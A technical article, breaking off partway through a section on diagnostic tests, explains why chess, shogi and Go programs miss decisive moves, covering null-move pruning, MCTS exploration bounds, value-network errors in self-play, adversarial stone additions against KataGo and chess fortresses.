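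Knowing about a quirk in a program is not always enough to beat it. In January 2012, Kunio Yonenaga, a former champion and the president of the Japan Shogi Association, played the program Bonkras. The developer of Bonanza, a related program, had told him that moving his king to a particular square on his first turn made such programs behave strangely. Yonenaga also played many practice games on a computer with Bonkras installed. According to Takizawa, Yonenaga seemed to be containing the program for a while, but then lost. His king move took Bonkras into unusual positions but did not set up a specific loss for it to overlook, unlike Akutsu's trap, which would cost AWAKE a bishop.

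### Whether depth was the fault

ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* says that any human player can see at once that Berliner's bishop on a4 is lost. A program could also recognize this if its evaluation included a good enough term for trapped pieces. It would then reject the pawn sacrifice without searching any deeper.

It is doubtful that a lack of depth was the cause, because the search did reach the position with the bishop on b3 and the evaluation misjudged it, which is the definition of an evaluation failure. By the same reasoning, every other depth failure would also be an evaluation failure, because with a perfect evaluation, searching one ply would always be enough. Conversely, one could blame any evaluation failure on a lack of depth, because a program that searched every line to the end of the game would need no evaluation.

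Even some of Berliner's original examples of the horizon effect are not clearly depth failures. He blamed the loss of the bishop on "improper quiescence", because the program's quiescence search considered captures but not moves that attack a trapped piece. He blamed the pawn's premature advance on a lack of knowledge and said that one could not usually fault the tree search in such cases.

Whether the bishop is lost depends on whether the pawn can advance safely, whether the bishop has another square and whether White can create a bigger threat first. An evaluation that works out these future moves is arguably doing a small search of its own. This applies less to a value network, which can learn from many games what trapped pieces look like and how those games end. It can then recognise a trapped piece without generating any moves.

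The same doubt applies to AWAKE. A large enough penalty for trapped bishops could have prevented the drop, and so could a search deep enough to include the bishop's capture and its consequences. If either repair worked, that alone would not identify the cause. A general test has to specify which part of the program stays fixed while the other changes.

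## Replies the search barely examines

A program can also overlook a move well within its search depth because it searched that move too little or not at all. Looking further ahead along other lines does not fix this selection failure, since the decisive move may be the opponent's very next one.

Every practical program neglects most moves. Sometimes this provably doesn't affect which move it chooses. When it does, it matters a lot whether a longer search would eventually find the neglected move.

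### Pruning that can change the answer

Alpha-beta pruning skips only branches that cannot affect the choice at the root, so an opponent gains nothing from knowing which ones the program skipped.

Null-move pruning, one of the shortcuts that Silver and colleagues listed for Stockfish, is riskier. In *Verified Null-Move Pruning*, David-Tabibi and Netanyahu (2008) state its underlying assumption that in every chess position, the best move is better than doing nothing. The program skips the turn of the side to move, then searches the resulting position less deeply than usual. If that side still does well enough for a cutoff, the program assumes that some real move would do at least as well and leaves the position without examining any real moves.

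The assumption fails in zugzwang, where every legal move worsens a player's position and the player would pass if the rules allowed it. Suppose White has a king on d6 and a pawn on e7, Black has only a king on e8, and it is Black's turn. Black's only legal move is king to f7. White's king then moves to d7, and the pawn promotes on the next turn. If Black could pass, White would have to either abandon the pawn or move the king to e6, which leaves Black with no legal move and draws the game.

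Suppose a program playing Black searches a line that leads to this position, and White already has a draw elsewhere, so a draw is enough for a cutoff. The program tries passing, finds the draw and skips the losing king move, so it treats White's pawn move to e7 as harmless. Searching deeper does not correct this, because passing draws at any depth. A contributor to the TalkChess forum thread *fixing the null move search "bug"* likewise complains that a program with null-move pruning may miss the best move even at infinite depth.

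Programs usually turn the shortcut off when a side has only its king and pawns left, which would prevent this mistake. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu also propose a check that works in other positions. When passing suggests a cutoff, their program still searches the real moves, but one ply less deeply than normal. If none of them reaches the value needed for the cutoff, the position is a zugzwang and the program searches it again at full depth. It uses ordinary null-move pruning below the position being checked, because checking every cutoff would take too long.

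This version was compared with the ordinary one on chess problems. R is the number of plies by which the search after a pass is shallower than normal.

| Method | Positions searched, 138 problems at 10 plies | Solved, of 138 | Mates in four found, of 434 | Mates in five found, of 353 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, R = 1 | 11.0 billion | 71 | 433 | 347 |
| Ordinary, R = 2 | 1.9 billion | 66 | 385 | 292 |
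| Ordinary, R = 3 | 0.9 billion | 65 | 379 | 286 |
| Checked, R = 3 | 1.4 billion | 71 | 431 | 340 |

A mate in four takes seven plies and the programs searched eight, so alpha-beta alone would have found all 434 mates. Standard null-move pruning with a depth reduction of R = 2, a common setting at the time, missed 49. Zugzwang can explain few of these misses, because David-Tabibi and Netanyahu left out positions in which a side had only its king and pawns. More likely, the reduced search after a pass ended before the opponent's threat took effect, so the pruning itself caused what Berliner called the horizon effect.

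Programmers accept such misses because the time saved lets the program search everything else more deeply. In the 1970s, selective programs lost to programs that examined every move, but after null-move pruning arrived, they won every world computer chess championship from 1992 until David-Tabibi and Netanyahu wrote their paper. The checked version scored 68.5 out of 100 against the ordinary one with R = 2. A contributor to another TalkChess thread, *What is verification search & what is it for ?*, thinks a similar check helps with chess problems but adds little playing strength, because zugzwang is relatively rare.

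### When the search first tries an unlikely move

Unlike null-move pruning, MCTS never discards a legal move for good, and a short calculation shows roughly when it first tries an unlikely one.

Suppose a position has had N visits, most of them through the move that currently looks best. Another move has a prior of P and no visits, so its PUCT bonus is cP√N. It has no average yet, and the program must assume a value for it. Let D be the amount by which this assumed value falls short of the best move's average. The best move's own bonus is small by now, because the search has visited it so often. If we ignore that bonus, the search tries the new move when

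cP√N > D, or N > (D/(cP))².

With c = 1 and D = 0.1, a move with a prior of 0.01 gets its first visit after about 100 visits to the position. A move with a prior of 0.0001, the figure DeepMind reported for Lee Sedol's move 78 against AlphaGo, gets its first visit after about a million. The number of visits required is inversely proportional to the square of the prior, so a move that is a hundred times less likely requires ten thousand times as many.

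These figures are rough, partly because they leave out the best move's bonus. If that move has a prior of 0.5, including its bonus raises the first figure from 100 to nearly 190, but the second by only about 1%. The calculation also treats D as fixed, although the best move's average shifts during the search, and c as constant, although some programs raise it slowly as visits accumulate.

The value assumed for an unvisited move can matter more than any of these. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modeled on AlphaZero, gives each unvisited move a "first-play-urgency value" in place of an average. If a program assumed that every new move was as good as the current best, D would be 0. Only the best move's bonus would delay the first visit, and a move with a prior of 0.0001 would be tried after about 5,000 visits instead of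 a million.

All these numbers are visits to the position where the move is available. If the program reaches that position through an earlier move that gets 1% of the visits, 100 visits there require 10,000 at the root.

### Refutations made of several unlikely moves

A move's first visit gives the search only one estimate from the value network, and if the move still looks 0.1 worse than the best one, the search goes elsewhere. That visit also halves the move's bonus, so the second visit comes only when the position has had about four times as many visits as it had at the first. By the same reasoning, the kth visit comes after about (kD/(cP))² visits to the position. With a prior of 0.01, a move gets its tenth visit after about 10,000 visits to the position.

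Suppose the opponent can refute the program's plan with two unlikely moves, each with a prior of 0.01, and the program's reply between them is forced. Until the second move is played, the line looks 0.1 worse for the opponent than his best alternative. The search tries the second move once the position before it has had about 100 visits. But those visits must all come through the first move, which gets its hundredth visit only after the position before it has had about a million. If the refutation takes three such moves, that position needs about 10^14 visits, which would take 40 years at AlphaZero's 80,000 positions a second.

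A low prior is most harmful when the value network also scores the early moves of a refutation poorly and its evaluation changes only at the last move. If the score rose after the first move, a single visit would raise that move's average, and the search would soon follow the line to its end.

### The D-chain

This kind of delay can happen without low priors. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) constructed a tree whose values alone mislead the search. Later work calls it the D-chain, where D is the number of steps and no longer a difference in value.

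A single player moves through a chain of ten steps, choosing at each one whether to stop or go on. Stopping at the first step gives a reward of 0.9, stopping at the second gives 0.8, and so on down to 0 at the tenth. Going on all ten times gives 1. The chain resembles a plan in which each preparatory move slightly weakens a player's position and the last move wins the game.

The best choice at the first step is to go on. But stopping there returns 0.9, while going on and stopping later returns at most 0.8. Until the search has reached the end once, going on therefore looks at least 0.1 worse than stopping. The same is true at the second step, where stopping returns 0.8 and going further has returned at most 0.7. To reach the end, the search must choose the worse-looking move at every step of a single visit.

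UCT, the standard form of MCTS before AlphaGo, has no priors, and its bonus depends only on visit counts. Coquelin and Munos described it as too optimistic, because it settles on branches that look good and may take a very long time to find better ones that looked bad at first. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (Painter, Baioumy and colleagues, 2024) tested UCT on the ten-step chain, and UCT recommended stopping at once for a reward of 0.9.

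*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in the original proofs and extends the result to the PUCT rule. It gives both moves a prior of 1/2 at every step, so the policy does not favour stopping. The proof gives a minimum number of visits at each step before the search can reach the end. With cP = 1, working backwards through the ten-step chain gives these minimums:

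| Step | Minimum visits before the search reaches the end |
|---|---|
| Tenth | 2 |
| Ninth | 6 |
| Eighth | 15 |
| Seventh | 37 |
| Sixth | 99 |
| Fifth | 324 |
| Fourth | 1,763 |
| Third | about 35,000 |
| Second | about 12 million |
| First | about 1.5 trillion |

At 80,000 visits a second, 1.5 trillion visits would take about seven months. The total grows for the same reason as in the refutation with three unlikely moves. For a position that looks worse than the alternative to get n visits, the position before it needs a number of visits that grows with n². Each extra step in a longer chain therefore roughly squares the total.

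For a chain of L steps, Orseau and Munos derive the general lower bound

2^(2^k), where k = L − 1 − 2 log₂(cL), rounded down.

Here c already includes the prior of 1/2. The bound is double-exponential, because its exponent grows exponentially with the length of the chain. It is crude for short chains and guarantees only 16 visits for the ten-step chain, but for 20 steps and c = 2 it gives 2^256, or about 10^77 visits. (Orseau and Munos print 2^2048 for this case, apparently because they used natural logarithms where the formula needs base 2.) A search that tried every sequence of 20 choices would find the reward after about a million attempts.

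The bound depends on the search repeatedly returning to the same endings. Orseau and Munos note that it would not apply to a program that never visited an ending twice, and they suggest removing this exception by replacing the endings with further branches. In most middle-game positions the alternatives already have further branches, so a program can keep visiting them for a long time.

### Shallow traps in chess

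We may learn little about real games from a tree built to mislead a search. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, point out that worst-case results on such trees cannot explain why UCT did so well in Go with a limited number of visits. If such trees were common, UCT should have failed in Go too.

The same three researchers had already found a milder version of the problem in chess. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (2010) defines a level-k trap as the position after a move that lets the opponent force a win within k plies. An ordinary minimax search of k + 1 plies from the position before that move will find the trap. The researchers checked 200 grandmaster games for traps up to level 5 after 15, 31, 47 and 63 plies. After 47 plies, about 12% of the games had one. In 200 games where a third of the moves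 were random, the figure was as high as 15%.

These percentages count positions in which at least one legal move loses quickly, even if no competent player would consider that move. They don't measure how often players actually make such moves.

Ramanujan and colleagues tested whether UCT recognises traps by letting it search as many positions as minimax would need to recognise them. They then compared the value UCT gave the losing move with the values it gave good moves. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so the losing move should get −1.

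| Trap | UCT's best move | Best move by 7-ply minimax | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
| Level 3 | 0.020 | 0.013 | −0.012 |
| Level 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
| Level 7 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.004 |

UCT rated another move above the losing one on all four boards, so it would have avoided these traps. But at levels 5 and 7, it rated a forced loss within 0.01 of a good move. The table has only one board for each level, so the gaps could be larger or smaller on other boards.

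In a further test, Ramanujan and colleagues ruled out the explanation that UCT had visited the losing move too rarely. They started the search inside the trap, so every visit passed through it, and allowed ten times as many visits as minimax needed. UCT soon found the win at level 3, and its value dropped to −1. At levels 5 and above, the value generally stayed above −0.15, although UCT found the level-7 win in some runs.

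UCT searched deeply enough, but it selected the wrong lines. In the level-7 trap, nearly 95% of its exploration went to positions more than seven plies deep, some of them as deep as 20, while a much shorter win lay elsewhere in the tree.

Ramanujan and colleagues thought traps that quickly lose the game were very unlikely in Go, because the player with more territory wins and a game rarely ends abruptly. This would help to explain UCT's better record in Go. Still, a large group of stones can die within a few plies, and its owner then loses a lot of territory even though the game continues. Their 2012 paper called the equivalent in chess a soft trap, where the opponent gains a large advantage but not an immediate win. In 52% of 50 complete grandmaster games, there was at least one position where a two-ply and an eight-ply search disagreed sharply about the value of the best move.

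The UCT in the trap tests judged positions by random playouts and had no policy network, so its results do not apply directly to AlphaZero. Even with a proper chess evaluation instead of playouts, UCT at 50,000 visits per move was only about as strong as a two-ply minimax search in the 2012 tests. AlphaZero later went unbeaten in 100 games against Stockfish, which suggests that good networks can help MCTS avoid most traps in chess.

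Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, give a position in which White wins by moving a pawn from c3 to c4, but Leela Chess Zero's policy network assigns a prior probability of 50.4% to a different pawn move, which loses. In another position, Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves. Zhou and Riis chose their examples to show weaknesses, so the positions do not show how often Leela makes such mistakes.

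### Finding the reply too late

Even after MCTS finds a refutation, its averages take time to reflect it. In the small tree, suppose the search has visited A 10,000 times, with an average of 0.6, when it discovers the rare reply, and every later visit to A returns 0.1. A's average takes another 2,500 visits to fall to 0.5, the value of B. Because the program plays the most-visited move, B must then overtake A's 12,500 visits before time runs out to be played.

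Ramanujan and colleagues tested UCT on artificial trees where the losing first move looked better on average than the winning one. UCT took an average of 36 visits to settle on the winning move when the critical moves were shallow for both sides and the first samples happened to favor it. It took about 33,000 when the critical moves were deep and the first samples were misleading. They considered backing up the best value instead of the average, but found that this tends to make the search brittle.

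### Exploration noise and forced visits

The most direct way to find neglected moves is to make the search visit them. AlphaZero does this during training by replacing each prior at the root with a mix of 75% prior and 25% random noise. In Go, most of the noise goes to a few moves. If a move with a prior of 0.0001 receives 20% of the noise, its new prior is about 0.05. With c = 1 and D = 0.1, the search then tries it after about 4 visits instead of a million.

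The noise affects only the root, but in self-play the opponent's reply becomes a root move one turn later and can receive noise then. If the reply scores well in the search, the search visits it more often, and the policy network learns to give it a higher prior. A refutation that requires several unlikely moves is still hard to discover this way.

KataGo goes further and guarantees some moves a minimum number of visits during training. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced the program, any root move that has been visited once must receive at least √(2PN) visits, where P is the move's prior after noise and N is the total number of visits. Suppose P is 0.05, N is 800 and the first visit suggests that the move is 0.5 worse than the best one. The ordinary rule would give it about 3 visits, whereas KataGo gives it 9. Because the minimum grows with the square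 root of N, the visits forced on a bad move take up a smaller share of a longer search.

Most of these visits go to bad moves. They use up search time, and they would also train the policy network to recommend those moves, because the network learns to predict how the search distributed its visits. KataGo therefore removes forced visits from the training data unless the search came to rate the move highly enough to justify them.

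Leela adds no noise when it plays real games, so exploration during training helps in those games only if the networks have learned from what that exploration found. Forcing the search to visit weaker-looking moves during a game would leave less time for stronger-looking ones. In chess, visiting every four-ply sequence just once takes about 1.5 million visits, and each visit gives only one estimate of the position at the end of the sequence.

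Coquelin and Munos proposed a larger bonus near the root, where a good branch can stay hidden for longest. This avoids the double-exponential delay, but the search then divides its visits almost equally between two moves for a time that grows exponentially with depth. This happens even if one move always gives a reward of 0 and the other always gives a reward of 1.

Another method that Painter and colleagues tested chooses moves partly at random and adds a bonus for keeping many options open. It quickly finds the reward of 1 in the ten-step chain. If the last step pays only 0.5, the player should stop at once for 0.9, but the method recommends continuing. At its standard setting, it assigns continuing a value of 2.74, mostly from the bonus for the many choices along the chain. A smaller bonus corrects the recommendation but often leaves too little exploration to find the reward in the original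 chain. Painter and colleagues therefore designed two variants that explore at random but base the final recommendation on the rewards alone.

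## Positions the program judges wrongly

Finding the opponent's decisive move doesn't help a program that misjudges the resulting position. Value networks, hand-written evaluations and random playouts all make such errors, each in its own kinds of positions.

### Why self-play leaves gaps

Self-play rarely reaches the positions that the program avoids, so few game results correct the value network's estimates there. The network can also learn false estimates for positions that do come up. The estimate v that minimises the training error (z − v)² is the average of the game results z. Suppose Black can win a certain kind of position only with a difficult sequence of moves, which the program finds in one game out of ten. White then wins nine training games out of ten, so the average of z is 0.8 on the scale from −1 to 1, and the network learns that White has a 90% chance of winning. That estimate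 is correct for a game between two copies of the program, but badly wrong against an opponent who knows the sequence.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, note that self-play tends to find the easily discovered exploits, which training then removes, leaving those the program seldom finds. Nobody can count these in Go or chess, because nobody knows the true value of most positions. Researchers have therefore looked for the same errors in games small enough to solve exactly.

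### Perfect play with a faulty value network

In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe for 500,000 games. It quickly learned to play optimally, which they checked in 1,000 games against a perfect opponent. They then compared the value network's estimate with the true result in every legal position.

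They measured each error as the squared difference between the network's evaluation and the true result, with a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If the true result is a draw, the error can't exceed 1, so an error above 1 means that the network favoured the losing side. The maximum is 4, when the network predicts a certain win for the losing side. Their figures imply that about 4% of all legal positions had an error above 3. Many of the errors were above 3.5, so when the network was wrong, it often rated the losing side as very likely to win.

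The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never reached. The network's average generalisation error was 1.44, while scoring every position as a draw would have given an average error of at most 1.

Grupen and colleagues also trained a version of AlphaZero whose games began from random legal positions, to see how well it could do if it saw every position. That version made no errors above 3. This shows that the network could learn the right values, and that the large errors came from the positions that ordinary self-play left out.

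AlphaZero could play perfectly despite these errors because it searched 25 positions before each move. Near the end of a game, that is enough to reach finished positions, whose results need no estimate. Good play also avoids many of the misjudged positions. A perfect record from the starting position was therefore weak evidence of the value network's quality.

In some of these positions, the policy network chose the winning move while the value network predicted a loss. Grupen and colleagues call this policy-value misalignment. It can happen because no term in AlphaZero's training loss compares the policy with the value.

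To measure the misalignment, they turned the value network into a second policy. It gives each move a a probability proportional to e^v(a), where v(a) is the estimated value of the position after the move for the player who made it. They then computed

D = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π_v(a)),

where π is the policy from AlphaZero's search, π_v is the policy from the value network and the sum runs over the legal moves. D is 0 if the two policies are identical, and grows as they diverge.

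The size of D is hard to interpret, because values between −1 and 1 can't make π_v strongly favor one move. Suppose a position has seven legal moves, one winning and six losing. Even if the value network rates all seven perfectly and the search always picks the winning move, D is about 0.59. D is more useful for comparing two programs on the same positions.

Grupen and colleagues looked for errors in Connect Four, which has too many positions to check one by one, by making a trained AlphaZero play its lowest-rated move every turn. In 100,000 such games, they collected more than 50,000 different endgame positions with a value error above 1. This shows that AlphaZero misjudges many positions, but not that these positions are common in normal games, since no sensible player would make those moves.

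They also changed the training in two ways. The program sometimes chose its move by looking one move ahead with the value network, so that bad values could be corrected. For each training position, they added the rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copy whose value estimate differed most from the original's. In tic-tac-toe, errors above 3 fell from about 4% of positions to 0.6%. On the Connect Four positions they had collected, D fell from 0.975 to 0.425 and the average value error from 2.36 to 1.29. The improved network still did worse than rating every one of those positions a draw, which would have given an average error of 1 because they are all wins or losses.

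### Nim and the parity rule

Training on more positions doesn't help much if the network can't learn the rule that determines their value. *Impartial Games* tests this with Nim, in which two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

A simple rule gives the winner. Write the size of each heap in binary and count the 1s in each column. If every column has an even number of 1s, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every column even. The starting position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 looks like this:

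| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The eights and ones columns are odd. Removing the whole heap of 9 makes them even and wins.

A column's parity is whether it is odd or even. Parity is hard for neural networks to learn because partial information is worthless. If one digit is hidden, the column is as likely to be odd as even, however many other digits are visible. In Go, by contrast, someone who sees three-quarters of the board can usually make a reasonable guess about who is ahead. A network can start with rough guesses like these and refine them, which it can't do with parity.

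Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. They counted the value network's estimate as correct if it was positive in a won position and negative in a lost one. After training, the network was correct in about 90% of positions with five heaps, a little over 60% with six and about 50% with seven.

The 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because a network that called every five-heap position a win would be right just as often. Whatever the sizes of the first four heaps, exactly one of the ten possible sizes for the fifth (0 to 9) makes every column even, so the player to move wins in nine positions out of ten. With six or seven heaps, calling every position a win would be right more than 92% of the time. If the 10,000 random positions that Zhou and Riis used for the larger games contained wins in these proportions, their network did far worse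 than a constant answer.

The five-heap network had nonetheless learned something about particular positions. In the starting position, its policy gave the winning move a prior of 97.9%. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, however, it gave a prior of 97.4% to taking eight counters from the heap of nine, which loses, when the only winning move is to take seven from that heap.

The value network correctly rated the position after the policy's top move as lost, at −0.99, but the program still didn't find the winning move in more than four million visits. The reported percentages imply that it had visited the winning move once after 65,536 total visits and about nine times by the end. A low prior alone doesn't explain this, because an accurate estimate on the first visit would have made the search return to that move immediately. The value network probably misjudged the position after the winning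 move as well.

With seven heaps, the priors at the start were almost uniform and the values close to zero. After four million visits, two winning moves had received only 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits. (Zhou and Riis list a third, taking seven from the heap of 9, but that move loses. Taking three would win.)

Two control experiments tested whether parity caused the errors. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with lookup tables that stored a separate policy and value for each five-heap position. The table's policy was about twice as accurate as the network's, which suggests that the network generalised poorly. But the table's values were no better, so the experiment does not show that parity caused the value errors.

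In the second, each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time to avoid running out of moves first, and the program learned it within ten rounds of training. Its success rules out a general fault in the program, but is weaker evidence about parity, because a game in which players should always take one counter is easier in other ways too.

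Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in every legal position. Their example is a game with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1. The first player wins by removing the heap of 2, after which the order of the remaining moves does not matter. A program can become a champion by memorising that one move. To be an expert, it must also play the heap of 2 correctly when 57 or 58 heaps of 1 remain, and the correct move depends on whether that number is odd.

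Chess and Go do not usually depend on parity in this way, though parity can decide some chess endgames where each side waits for the other to run out of harmless moves and fall into zugzwang. Zhou and Riis also used a small network and short training runs, and they do not claim that a program like AlphaZero could never learn Nim.

### Moves checked by exact solvers

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, July 2026) tested the gap between strong and perfect play in two other games, Connect Four and Chomp, by comparing an AlphaZero-style program's moves with those of exact solvers. Chomp starts with a rectangular grid. On each turn, a player picks a square and removes it together with everything below it and to its right. The player who has to take the top-left square loses.

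On 9 by 9 and 10 by 10 Chomp boards, the program played perfectly in the games examined. The winning strategy on square boards is simple. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the losing one, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then answers each move in one with the same move in the other. Non-square boards lack this symmetry, and the program did much worse on them.

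Kong and colleagues then added an auxiliary loss to the training. In positions that the solver had labelled, it penalised the policy network for giving low probability to the solver's best moves:

−Σ q(a) log p(a).

Here p is the network's policy and q gives almost all its probability to the best moves. The search and the targets for the value network stayed the same. The table shows how often the program then chose one of the solver's best moves in 60 complete games against itself and in positions reached by random moves.

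| Game | Complete games, ordinary training | Complete games, auxiliary loss | Random positions, ordinary training | Random positions, auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 17 of 34 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | 47.4% | 100% | 14 of 35 | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 33 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

With the auxiliary loss, the program made no mistakes in 60 complete games on the 10 by 11 Chomp board, but it chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 random positions. It was therefore a champion, but not an expert, in Zhou and Riis's sense.

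The table doesn't show how much the value network contributed to the errors, because Kong and colleagues scored the final moves, which also depend on the policy and the search. The Connect Four solver also ranks faster wins higher, so a move that wins more slowly counts as a mistake. Training for Connect Four took 20 rounds of 700 games, or 14,000 in all, whereas Grupen and colleagues used 7.5 million. Longer training might have removed many of the errors.

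The study gives direct evidence that self-play can produce misleading results. In the Connect Four games played after ordinary training, the solver found 814 positions in which the player to move would lose against perfect play. That player won from 117 of them (14.4%) because the opponent made a mistake. A value network trained on these games would be given the wrong winner for those positions.

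The auxiliary loss did not fix this. The rate rose to 17.4% in Connect Four and from 3.1% to 14.0% on the smaller Chomp board, though it fell from 4.3% to zero on the larger one. Better moves by both sides do not necessarily make the game results more accurate, since a lost position gets the wrong result whenever the winning side makes a mistake later. Go and full-size chess also have no exact solver to supply the extra training signal.

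### Two extra stones in Go

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for similar errors in Go without knowing the positions' true values. They took positions from real games and added one or two stones that should make no difference, usually deep inside territory one player already controlled. If KataGo then changed its estimate or its move drastically, it had probably made a mistake.

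To check that the stones were harmless, they used KataGo with 800 visits per move as an examiner. Each added stone could change the examiner's estimate of the winning chances by at most 0.1. Because the stones might fool the examiner too, they made it consider the move that was best before the stones were added.

They then tested KataGo with fewer visits. A value attack succeeded if the program's estimate was within 0.15 of the examiner's before the change and at least 0.5 away after it. A policy attack succeeded if the program chose a good move before the change and a move that reduced its winning chances by at least 0.5 after it. The tests used 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had played against itself.

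| KataGo's visits per move | Games with a successful value attack | Games with a successful policy attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

These percentages are the share of games in which the attack found at least one misjudged position, not KataGo's error rate. At 50 visits, the value attacks evaluated an average of about 76,000 positions per game, so KataGo misjudged a small fraction of the altered positions. A patient attacker could still find a misjudged position in most games, though the 58% is only 11 games out of 19.

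One policy attack added stones in two corners of the board. KataGo, playing Black with 50 visits, then saved four of its own stones when it could have killed a large white group. Even amateurs could see that this was wrong. According to Lan and colleagues, the search missed the killing move because the move's prior was too low, so this is a selection failure. The value attacks are better evidence of evaluation failures, especially at one visit, where the program relies on the value network alone.

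Playing strength did not predict resistance to value attacks. KataGo won more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero, another open-source Go program, when both used 800 visits. Yet the attack had to try about 37,500 positions per game on average against Leela Zero's network and only about 6,200 against KataGo's. KataGo was more resistant than Leela Zero to policy attacks.

Three amateurs checked 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed that the stones were meaningless in 90 of them and, after longer thought, in the other 10. They could confirm every bad move by a network without search, but only 70% of the bad moves by a program with search, whose mistakes were subtler. The evidence that the other 30% were bad comes mainly from KataGo's own larger search.

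Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the board, and after two stones are added, this history implies that KataGo has just played a pointless move. An attacker who could force KataGo to play a particular stone would also have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

The move history accounts for some of the errors. In the example with the white group, the network found the killing move even without search when the history listed a relevant white move as the last one, even though the stones on the board were the same. Lan and colleagues also tried averaging the policies for two different move orders. This reduced the success rate of policy attacks on the network from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with two. The test did not cover value attacks, and the second move order was also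 artificial.

Even if the objection is right, a strong player should be able to judge a legal position however it arose. But the experiment does not show how an opponent could cause the error during a game. Wang and colleagues found a way to do this with cyclic groups, which are connected groups of stones that form a closed ring around other stones.

### Fortresses in chess

Hand-written evaluations have the same weakness, even though they do not learn from self-play. Programmers base them on features that usually matter, so they are inaccurate in positions where those features are irrelevant.

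In a chess fortress, the weaker side has arranged its pieces so that the stronger side cannot break through, however much material it has. In a simple example, White has a king, a bishop that moves on dark squares and a pawn on the leftmost file, while Black has only a king, which stands in the corner where the pawn must promote. That corner is a light square, so the bishop can never attack it. If White takes away the king's other squares without giving check, Black has no legal move and the game is a draw by stalemate. But an evaluation that counts material, with a bishop worth 3 and a pawn worth 1, puts White 4 points ahead.

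A deeper search does not quickly correct this, because White can keep moving the bishop without losing it and stay 4 points ahead in the count. Programmers can add a rule for this particular ending, or a table of exact results for positions with few pieces. They can't do that for every fortress with many pieces and a chain of blocked pawns, where a small change may open a way through.

The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura exploited this weakness in 2008, in a blitz game against Rybka, then one of the strongest chess programs. By the usual account, each side had three minutes for the whole game. Nakamura played Black, blocked the position with pawns, gave up some material and moved his pieces back and forth. Rybka had more material and evaluated its position as winning, but it could not break through the blocked pawns.

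Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw if both sides have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Rybka eventually made a pawn move to avoid the draw, which opened the position in Nakamura's favour, and he won after 271 moves. The evaluation error made the pawn move look reasonable. If a program's evaluation puts it 2 points ahead, giving up a pawn and being 1 point ahead scores higher than a draw at 0. But if the blocked position is really a draw, the extra material is worth nothing, and opening the position can turn a draw into a loss.

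Rybka's limited search depth also contributed, because the draw was up to a hundred plies away when the count began. The program could not search nearly that far in a blitz game, so it could shuffle its pieces for a long time before the draw came within range of its search and affected its choice of moves.

### Random playouts in Go

Before value networks, Go programs evaluated positions with random playouts. These estimate who wins when both sides play badly, which can differ greatly from who wins when both play well.

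Suppose Black has two groups of stones, and each can live if Black answers White's attack correctly. White needs to kill one of them to win. If the random moves let each group die in 20% of playouts, independently of the other, both survive in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. The program therefore gives White a 36% chance of winning, although White cannot win if Black answers correctly. With three such groups, the estimate rises to 49%. More playouts from the same position bring the average closer to these wrong figures.

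In 2013, Shih-Chieh Huang and Martin Müller tested ten leading Go programs on positions with two safe groups and on positions with seki, and found that the programs had trouble with both. In seki, opposing groups share liberties and neither player can attack without losing his own stones, so both groups live if the players leave them alone. A random playout easily makes the fatal move that a competent player would avoid.

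## Telling a search failure from an evaluation failure

To find out why a program chose a bad move, a researcher can change one part of the program, keep the rest fixed and see whether it still chooses that move. Four tests of this kind are practical. Their results can disagree, and they mean little unless the researcher states the search budget.

### Four tests

The easiest test is to play the opponent's decisive reply and let the program search again from there. If its estimate drops on the first visit, the value network could evaluate the position, but the earlier search had explored it too little. A drop that comes only after many visits is harder to interpret, because the new search starts a ply later and so also looks further ahead. If the estimate stays high, the researcher can continue along the opponent's winning line and note the move at which it falls.

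One can also keep doubling the visits with the same network until the program changes its move. This measures how much search it takes to correct the mistake, but doesn't identify the cause. For that, one can check how many visits the decisive reply received. If it had almost none until the program changed its move, a low prior probably kept the search from exploring it. If it had thousands all along, the estimates of the positions after it must have been wrong.

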